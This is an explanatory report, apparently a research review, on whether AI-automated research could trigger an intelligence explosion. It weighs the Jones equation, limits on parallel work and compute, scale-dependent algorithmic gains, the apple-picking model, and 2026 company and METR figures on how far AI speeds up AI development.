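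Researchers have, however, also fitted the equation to technologies that improved much faster than "a few percent a year": computer chips, at 35% a year, and the chess engine Stockfish, at 55%. OpenAI's combined staff and computing grew about threefold a year. The equation is therefore reasonably well supported when research input grows quickly but gradually, but its predictions about a sudden 1,000-fold increase have very weak support. Davidson and Houlden's simulation partly avoids this problem because they set the initial speed-up by judgement.

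### How many researchers can work at once

Under the Jones equation, each doubling of research input multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, however many researchers are already at work. Enough researchers could therefore make any amount of progress in any length of time, however short. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because the copies would still have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

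In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let them do more of this work in parallel. Trammell calls such tools and methods "parallelization technology". In AI research, they include software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

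In his model, effective research input depends on whichever is scarcer, raw research input (I) or parallelization technology (P). A simple way to write this in the notation of the Jones equation is

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × (the smaller of I and P)^λ

Ho and Whitfill describe a smoother version, which combines research input with the technology level A in a CES function whose elasticity of substitution is below 1. In both versions, the current level of technology limits how much extra research input can speed up current progress.

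Suppose that AI does all the research on fixed hardware, so that I grows in proportion to A, and that P grows in proportion to A^q. Trammell's three cases then depend on q:

- If q is at least 1, parallelization technology keeps up with research input, and progress accelerates if r is above 1, as before.
- If q is below 1 but q × r is above 1, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If q × r equals 1, growth is steady. Automation may have raised the growth rate, but it does not keep rising.

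Growth slows if q × r is below 1. In the earlier example, r was 1.2 and A became infinite after 45 months. If P is the scarcer input from the start and q is 0.9, q × r is 1.08 and A takes about 110 months to become infinite. If q is 0.8, q × r is 0.96 and progress slows.

Trammell thinks research input has usually been scarcer than the ability to coordinate it, so we can learn little about q from past growth rates. In his model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to show that one would happen.

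Trammell gives two reasons why AI research cannot be perfectly parallel. First, training runs and experiments include computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more simultaneous experiments but do not shorten this sequence. Second, a million AI researchers are useful only if they try different things and learn from each other's results. Copies of one system share its biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

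AI researchers would also have advantages over people. They can share code and experiment logs without years of training, and developers may learn to make them more varied. Trammell expects a large one-off increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. This would delay the point at which coordination limits progress but would not change q or the long-run condition.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the stronger claim that new insights come one after another and that extra copies of an AI system do not help produce them. A system that thought 100 times as fast as a person could still do a person's year of such work in a few days. The claim comes from a theoretical model. If it is right, the speed of AI researchers matters much more than their number. Davidson and Houlden also give speed more weight than numbers, but in their model extra copies still help.

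Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, faster to train. The results would show when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far investment can move that point, which would be the first real evidence on q. Until then, the objection rules out a literal infinity or doublings that take minutes, but leaves open whether progress accelerates.

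### Retraining new models

Companies also need time to turn better software into better AI researchers. According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can take three months or more, and there is no direct evidence on how much this would hold back an explosion. A company could keep improving an existing model through further training instead of starting again, but nobody knows how much improvement that would allow.

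It could also use more efficient training to shorten its runs. If researchers repeated the 30-fold efficiency gain in Eth and Davidson's example for every new model, each run would take a third as long as the last. A three-month run would be followed by runs of one month, ten days and about three days. But researchers would have to find each 30-fold improvement in less time than the last.

The threshold at r = 1 would remain even if every training run took three months, as in the earlier calculation with a three-month wait. Allowing for retraining barely changed Davidson and Houlden's results, but they assume that companies can shorten training as software improves. That is plausible for a while, but training time cannot shrink to zero. Retraining therefore matters most to forecasts in which several generations of AI follow each other within weeks.

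### Numbers against ability

The Jones equation treats research input as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Ho and Whitfill object that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world. This is a good reason not to apply the equation to AI systems that cannot do the research. Tadepalli's model addresses the problem by separating what AI can do from how cheaply AI can do it.

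Once AI matches the best human researchers at every task, the objection may instead imply a higher coupling exponent c, which would make an explosion more likely. Many published models convert a more capable system into an equivalent number of copies. Chan and colleagues note that a gain in ability may be worth more than this conversion allows if no number of mediocre researchers could replace a genius.

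Ho and Whitfill note, however, that if A measured intelligence instead of effective compute, it would probably have grown much more slowly in the past, which would lower the estimate of r. But this is a change of units, so c would rise to match. Researchers would still need to know how much more a better AI system discovers.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the equation) offers a framework for measuring this "marginal return to intelligence". In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. Greater intelligence may therefore add much more in some fields than in others.

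AI systems might also become better only at a narrow kind of research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from "broad" ones that matter for the wider economy. An explosion in narrow capabilities would not necessarily lead to one in broad capabilities.

### Gains that depend on scale

A single number for software quality makes sense only if an improvement helps everyone who uses it by about the same amount. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the most important improvements in language models help companies with large training budgets far more than those with small ones.

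Earlier work estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same performance. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. At this small scale, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, together made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

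Next, they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. A transformer without most of the refinements made since 2017 improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one, so those refinements did not explain the widening gap between transformers and LSTMs.

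Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, about 10^22 operations.

| Source of the gain | Increase in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data (Chinchilla) | 3.7 times |
| All other improvements | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms. The total corresponds to 2.1-fold progress a year. These figures replace the higher ones that Epoch AI reported from the study.

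The extrapolation is the weak point because the largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters. The Chinchilla gain also comes from a calculation, not a training experiment, and better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain even if the difference in how the designs scale is 25% larger or smaller.

A smaller study by Josephson and his team had similar results. They tested improvements on a model with 165 million parameters, and three that work at any scale made it 3.5 times as efficient. Josephson estimates that changes requiring large amounts of compute have provided perhaps 99% of the total gain in language models, mainly because of the transformer.

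### What scale-dependence means for fixed compute

On fixed hardware, old discoveries stop becoming more valuable. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of models that share the same modern design but train with more compute every year. The models become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but they show no progress when compared with an ordinary transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as it is. The 63% annual gain depends on growing compute, so it would stop if compute stopped growing.

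Estimates of r that attribute this growth to researchers are too high for a model that holds compute fixed. A 63% annual gain is a continuously compounded rate of 0.49 a year. If larger training runs produced that much of the growth in Ho and Whitfill's company-based estimate, software progress from research would be 0.61 a year instead of 1.1, and r would fall from 0.96 to 0.53. The same adjustment to Ho's best guess of tenfold progress a year would lower r from 2.0 to 1.6. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how much of the recent gain came from scale.

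However, estimates of efficiency growth should also count improvements that work better at some scales than at others. A company that discovered a successor to the transformer would get the full benefit at its own scale immediately, even if it never bought another chip. The lowest of Tadepalli's estimates, 0.09 a year, includes only improvements that work equally well at every scale.

The estimate of r therefore depends on the level at which compute is fixed. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the discoveries made between 2012 and 2023 raised compute efficiency about 20-fold for training runs of 10^16 operations and 3,360-fold at the compute budgets of 2023. With the same research input, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input would give an r about 2.7 times as high at the larger budget. A leading AI company that stopped adding chips would have its compute fixed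 at a very high level.

Finding another innovation like the transformer may still be hard. Only two large scale-dependent gains occurred in eleven years, so progress might come in jumps instead of following the equation's smooth path. An innovation of this kind may also look unimpressive in a small test. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on weaker chips than Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and with less than a tenth of the chip-hours. Josephson takes this as evidence that algorithms can make up for limited hardware, but he notes that DeepSeek's most useful innovations work best at scale.

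This objection has the best experimental support of all those to using past estimates of r, and it makes an explosion on fixed hardware less likely. Ho reached the same conclusion in his review for Epoch AI, although he does not think the bottleneck is strong enough to rule out an explosion. He gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year, near the lower end of Davidson's 10–40% range.

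### Progress from better data

The earlier estimate of 22,000-fold is still 6.5 times Gundlach and colleagues' total. Better data could explain part of the gap. One research group claims a 10-fold efficiency gain from its carefully filtered dataset, but most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in its tests.

If better data matters as much as Ho thinks, fixed hardware might be less of an obstacle, because a company can improve its data without training larger models. AI systems could check and filter text, write new exercises and build practice environments for other AI systems. Chan and colleagues note that this already works well in mathematics and coding, where computers can check answers quickly. In fields such as biology, feedback from the real world is slower and more expensive.

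Some data gains would not help much at the frontier, though. Training a small model to imitate a larger one counts as a large rise in efficiency, but it does not improve the company's best model, which has no more capable model to imitate. An explosion driven by data would need methods that let AI systems surpass the models they learn from.

### Exponents that change

All the estimates of λ and β describe research by people, and AI may change both exponents. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay on Jones and Tonetti's work, suggests that AI could lower β by making it easier to find and combine earlier results. AI could also raise λ by helping researchers choose what to work on.

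Small changes would be enough to cross the threshold. The Stockfish estimates of λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48 give an r of 0.81. If AI raised λ to 0.49, r would be 1.02. But λ could also fall if thousands of identical AI researchers kept having the same ideas.

A modeller can let the exponents change over time, but with enough freedom to choose how they change, the modeller could produce almost any forecast. Until someone measures the exponents for research by AI, the possibility of change is therefore a reason to widen the range for r in both directions rather than to shift it up or down.

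### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, propose a different rule for the period when AI can do some research alone but cannot replace people. They compare ideas to apples on a tree. People can eventually reach every apple, while an AI agent picks quickly but reaches only the low ones.

Let s be the share of ideas within the agent's reach, H the spending on human research and M the spending on agents. The constants a and b are the rates at which people and agents find ideas. The share of ideas still undiscovered is

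s × e^(−aH − bM) + (1 − s) × e^(−aH)

The first term covers ideas both people and the agent can reach, and the second covers ideas only people can reach. Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the ideas and finds them ten times as quickly for the same money (a = 0.1 and b = 1).

| Spending | Ideas left, agents only | Ideas left, people only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 5 | 60% | 61% |
| 10 | 60% | 37% |
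| 20 | 60% | 14% |

Agents are ahead at first, but they can never find the remaining 60%. The best plan in this example is to spend the first 1.8 units on agents and the rest on people.

Cunningham and Shetty show that the model can reproduce the Jones equation exactly when people do all the research. Data on human research therefore cannot distinguish the model from the Jones equation, even if the data fit that equation perfectly. Their predictions differ only once AI agents also do research.

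| Event | Jones equation | Apple-picking model |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable AI system adds to research input | The pace rises, then fades gradually as ideas get harder to find | Progress jumps, then soon returns to the human pace |
| A company doubles its spending on agents | The pace rises by up to 2^λ | Little changes if the agents have already found what they can reach |
| Two companies have equally good software | Agents are equally useful to both | Agents are more useful to the company that has used them less |

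The last row reflects a basic difference between the models. In the Jones equation, A is all we need to know about past research, whereas the apple-picking model also requires us to know which kinds of ideas are left.

Cunningham and Shetty's examples, which date from before April 2026, are consistent with this. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, a training method called Muon, saved 21%, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1% each. In another project, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small model over two days. It found about 20 useful ones, which together made training about 11% faster, but he did not consider them groundbreaking. There are few examples, and newer systems may be able to find deeper ideas. Frequent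 releases of new AI systems could also hide the jumps that the theoretical model predicts.

The model allows for an explosion. In a second version, which Cunningham and Shetty call a proof of concept, the ideas that agents find let the next generation reach higher. Progress sustains itself if there are enough ideas just above the current reach. For example, if extending the agents' reach by 10 centimetres yields enough ideas to extend the next generation's reach by 12, each step is larger than the last, but if it yields only enough for 8, the steps shrink.

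This condition plays the same role as r > 1, but it can hold at one height and fail at another. An acceleration could therefore stop at a gap where useful ideas are scarce, even if many remain higher up. The model gives a serious reason to doubt that the Jones equation suits today's AI agents, but a weaker one after full automation, when AI can reach everything that people can.

### The case for keeping the equation

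Once AI does the research, the Jones equation can lead to an explosion or not, depending on quantities that researchers can try to measure. This is an advantage over Romer's rule, which always leads to an explosion, and over extending past trends at a constant rate, which never does.

The equation also has a track record in many fields, including farming, drug development, computer chips and software. This record is weaker as a test of the equation's exact form, because most software estimates rest on a single average growth rate, and some value of r will fit any such rate. Stockfish provides a stricter test, but including research effort improved the predictions there only slightly.

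The equation's users also know of no better rule for turning research effort into progress. If research input keeps growing at its past rate, the equation gives roughly the same forecast as extending the past trend, and it still applies if research input speeds up. The alternatives are more realistic in some respects, but nobody has the data to estimate Trammell's q or the number of ideas just beyond an AI agent's reach.

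A modeller can also account for objections about limits on experiments, coordination and automation by lowering c, because all three limits reduce how quickly effective research input rises with A. Scale-dependent gains and the apple-picking model are harder to include because both need more than a single number to describe the state of the technology. For these reasons, the equation is better suited to comparing assumptions about fully automated research than to predicting its speed.

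### Experiments that could settle the disagreements

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and they propose three kinds of experiment.

The first test would measure how much software progress comes from data. Researchers could train old and new model designs on both old and new datasets and compare the gains. If most of the improvement came from the newer data, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely, although AI systems might learn to produce good data themselves. If most of it came from the newer designs, estimates of r based on algorithmic research would be more trustworthy. Running the test at several scales would also show whether Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation is right.

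The second is the randomised test of computing budgets described earlier. If researchers with small budgets did nearly as well as the others, a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle to an explosion. If progress fell almost in proportion to the budget, extra AI researchers would achieve little without more chips. The result would help resolve the conflict between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how easily labour replaces compute.

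The third experiment would test whether improvements found in small training runs also work in large ones. If small runs reliably identified the best ideas, researchers could test many more ideas on the same hardware. If the best ideas in small runs often failed in large ones, or ideas that failed in small runs often worked in large ones, each discovery would need a large test run, and the compute needed for testing would rise as models grew. This experiment is the hardest to run, because checking an idea at the frontier takes as much compute as training a frontier model, and only a few companies have that much.

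## Checking the equation against the record of AI companies

AI companies have already automated part of their research, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed figures on this automation. The Jones equation also applies to partly automated research, so researchers could in principle test it against these figures.

### The predicted speed-up

If AI tools multiply a company's effective research input, I, by u, the growth rate of A in the Jones equation rises by a factor of u^λ. If u is 1.5 and λ is 0.5, software grows 22% faster.

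The extra growth then fades, as it does after any one-off rise in research input. If software was improving threefold a year in steady state and β is 0.5, half of the extra growth disappears within about 13 months. Growth stays higher only if u keeps rising.

Current estimates of software progress are too imprecise to reveal a 22% increase in its growth rate. Such an increase would turn a threefold annual gain into a 3.8-fold gain, but Ho's 80% interval runs from twofold to 50-fold. It would shorten Epoch AI's eight-month doubling time for language models to six and a half months, well inside the confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. AI would have to multiply research input by 4.4 to raise the annual gain from threefold, Ho and Whitfill's figure, to tenfold, Ho's later best guess.

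### The strength of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate the strength of the feedback by multiplying r by the two elasticities that make up the coupling exponent c. Progress accelerates if the product is above 1. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score.

They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. To find how much capabilities improve with software efficiency, they compare models' index scores with their training compute. Each doubling of compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that a doubling of software efficiency has the same effect. With r at 1, progress therefore accelerates if a 4.5-point rise is enough to double research effort, which means research effort grows by about 15% per point.

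This calculation is rough because there is almost no direct evidence on how much research effort rises with capabilities. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which implies a feedback strength of 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have required a 12-fold gain.

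Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seems to be getting stronger. Their average could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, the feedback's current strength would be 1.1.

The strength of the feedback depends as much on other assumptions. Staff productivity affects only the labour part of research effort, so quadrupling productivity raises total effort by less than fourfold. The table shows how strong the feedback is for different weights on labour and rates of software progress, assuming research effort still triples every year.

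| Annual gain in software efficiency | Labour is all of research effort | Labour has a weight of one half | Labour has a weight of one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (r = 1) | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 10 times (r = 2.1) | 1.2 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2, close to the lowest value in the table.

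The fourfold figure is doubtful. It comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would lower the strength from 0.56 to between 0.14 and 0.28. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and consider the effect of better AI on algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the model.

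### What the companies measured

Most of the companies' figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Anthropic later added an R&D Automation Index, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. All the figures in the table are self-reported, and none measures r.

| Figure | Closest quantity in the equation | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
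| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | Automated share | People still supervise the work |
| Anthropic's typical engineer merges 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | Output on one kind of research task | Measures the amount of code, not its value |
| Anthropic's researchers report a fourfold gain in output | Productivity of research labour | Staff estimated their own gains |
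| Claude made a small training program run 52 times as fast | A, for one narrow problem | The goal and the test were fixed in advance |
| OpenAI's agents work 3.1 days for every day of human work | Amount of AI labour | A day of agent work may be worth less than a human day |
| OpenAI's experiments per researcher are at a record high | Research input | The supply of compute also grew |

Anthropic's index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works fully autonomously, so the automated share is still zero if only fully autonomous work counts.

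If we count the 26% as automated anyway, unlimited AI labour on those tasks would raise research input at most 1.8-fold in the task-based model with σ = 0.5. With λ at 0.5, software growth would rise by at most 35%. A large change in the index could therefore have a modest effect on progress. But this calculation leaves out AI's collaboration on most of the remaining work.

Outsiders cannot check the index. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic rated 378 categories of work and weighted them by staff time, but published only the overall shares. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

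Rapid progress on one problem, such as the 52-fold speed-up, may not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI improves only one of two necessary algorithms. If both initially use the same amount of compute, making one 52 times as efficient makes the whole process less than twice as efficient, and further gains then depend on the other algorithm. The feedback could be strong enough for acceleration at first and weaken once AI had made the easy improvements.

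OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days measures how long agents run. If a day of agent work were worth a day of human work, research input would be 4.1 times as high and, with λ at 0.5, software would improve about twice as fast. But between January and July, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to grow as fast as these measures.

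Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to question forecasts of rapid automation. He finds that the length of real research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest. This is evidence about how quickly the human share of research shrinks. With the other parameters at Tadepalli's central values, the capability return falls below 1 if the time horizon takes more than about 15 months to double. However, Naam's evidence covers only four months, and researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

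### Anthropic's faster progress

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, which studied Anthropic with extensive access to the company. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, METR found that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. This implies that Anthropic did not think it had met the definition yet.

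According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in late 2025. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

The Jones equation gives a rough estimate of how much AI would have to contribute. Suppose software provided half of Anthropic's earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume for AI in general, and compute kept contributing at the same rate. Software growth would then have to triple for total progress to double. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it multiplied software growth by 2.6. With λ at 0.5, AI would have had to raise research input 6.8-fold.

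That is more than the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's researchers reported in March. If that fourfold gain applied to all research input, λ would have to be about 0.7. If labour had a weight of only one third, research input would rise just 1.6-fold, and λ would have to be 2.1, far above the values modellers usually assume. AI's contribution may have grown between March and October. If it didn't, other causes, such as new training methods or more experimental compute, probably explain more of the acceleration than METR guessed.

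Critics of the study complain that Anthropic removed too much data from the public version. Some also argue that Anthropic's progress depends on compute spending that is growing even faster. METR's finding about training compute does not fully answer this objection, because experiments and AI researchers also use compute. METR also relied on Anthropic's internal capabilities index instead of the public one.

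Even a confirmed doubling would not show that r is above 1, because a jump in research input speeds up progress at any value of r. To learn about r, we would need to know whether the faster pace continued without further growth in staff and compute.

### Why a steady trend fits several values of r

Epoch AI's public index shows no comparable recent jump. Todd dates the start of its faster trend to early 2024 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. As of September 2026, Epoch AI put the index's rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. This need not contradict METR's finding, because one company can speed up by catching up with its rivals while the industry's best score keeps rising at the same rate.

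The rate of software progress is hard to infer from the index, so a steady trend does not establish that automation has achieved little. If each doubling of effective compute adds 4.5 points, a rise of 14 points a year means about 3.1 doublings. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, or 2 to 2.3 doublings, which leaves software improving about 1.7- to 2.2-fold a year. If each doubling added 3.5 points instead, software would be improving 3.2- to 4-fold a year.

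The growth of research input is just as uncertain. The table assumes that software improves threefold a year and that β is 0.5. It shows r for different rates of input growth, and for small changes in the pace of improvement that the index might miss.

| Annual growth of research input | r if software growth is steady | r if software growth is rising by 10% a year | r if software growth is falling by 10% a year |
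|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 4.5-fold | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 9-fold | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

If software provides at most half of AI progress, a 10% change in software growth would alter the slope of the index by less than one point a year. The same steady trend could therefore occur if r is above 1 and inputs triple, or if r is much lower and AI labour adds greatly to research input.

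AI labour has grown quickly. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the median researcher's daily use of AI agents rose from about $50 in April to $600 in late August. But before June, OpenAI's agents still ran for less total time than its researchers worked. Research also takes time to reach a released model, so an index ending in September mostly reflects work from before this increase.

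Rising costs also do not show whether r is above or below 1. Noahpinion describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The Jones equation predicts rising costs whenever β is above zero, so we would expect them at both r = 0.8 and r = 1.2.

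### The data needed to estimate r

A company could estimate r much better than outsiders, because it knows how much research it does and how efficient its own software is. The table combines the main items from Cunningham and colleagues' list of useful data.

| Series | What it would measure | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to train and run models at fixed levels of performance | Growth of A | Uncertain estimates of training compute since 2024 |
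| Research staff, by role and seniority | Human labour | Total staff, which grew two- to threefold a year |
| Compute used for experiments | Experimental compute | A few estimates of its share of research compute |
| Compute used to run AI researchers | AI labour | Almost no spending data |
| Total research spending and input prices | The weight of each input | Estimates for several companies, but no series over time |
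| Research output with older and newer AI models | The coupling exponent c | Mostly surveys and benchmarks |

The efficiency series should cover several scales of training, since many improvements help large models more than small ones. An analyst could combine the inputs using spending shares as weights, as Ho and Whitfill did. If staff, experiments and AI labour made up 40%, 50% and 10% of spending and grew at continuous rates of 0.8, 1.2 and 3 a year, research input would grow at 0.32 + 0.60 + 0.30 = 1.22 a year. In steady state, dividing the growth rate of A by 1.22 would give r.

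A single year's spending shares would not be enough, because the shares are changing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If these agents accounted for 10% of research spending at the end of that period, they accounted for about 0.1% at the start. Weighting their growth by their share at each moment adds about 10% to research input over the six months, while using the final share throughout would add almost 60%.

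Measuring the last series in the table would require an experiment. For example, Anthropic could randomly assign some teams Claude Opus 4.7 and others Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher on Epoch AI's index, and compare their research output. The 15% threshold concerns the difference in output between these two groups, whereas the published surveys compare working with AI to working without it. The effect of one index point may be too small to detect, so comparing models further apart on the index would be more practical.

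Separating λ from β would also require monthly data that include sudden changes in research input. OpenAI's compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply on July 20, when the company temporarily shut down a service used for training after a security incident. Because the drop was not caused by a change in expected research gains, it could have served as a natural experiment, but OpenAI did not publish a matching series for software progress. New restrictions in August would have been less useful because, although compute for OpenAI's most advanced class of models fell by 59% in a week, work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

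Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, and how quickly their algorithms improve. Standard definitions would matter as much as disclosure, because Anthropic now reports the share of work that AI leads, while OpenAI reports how long its agents run.
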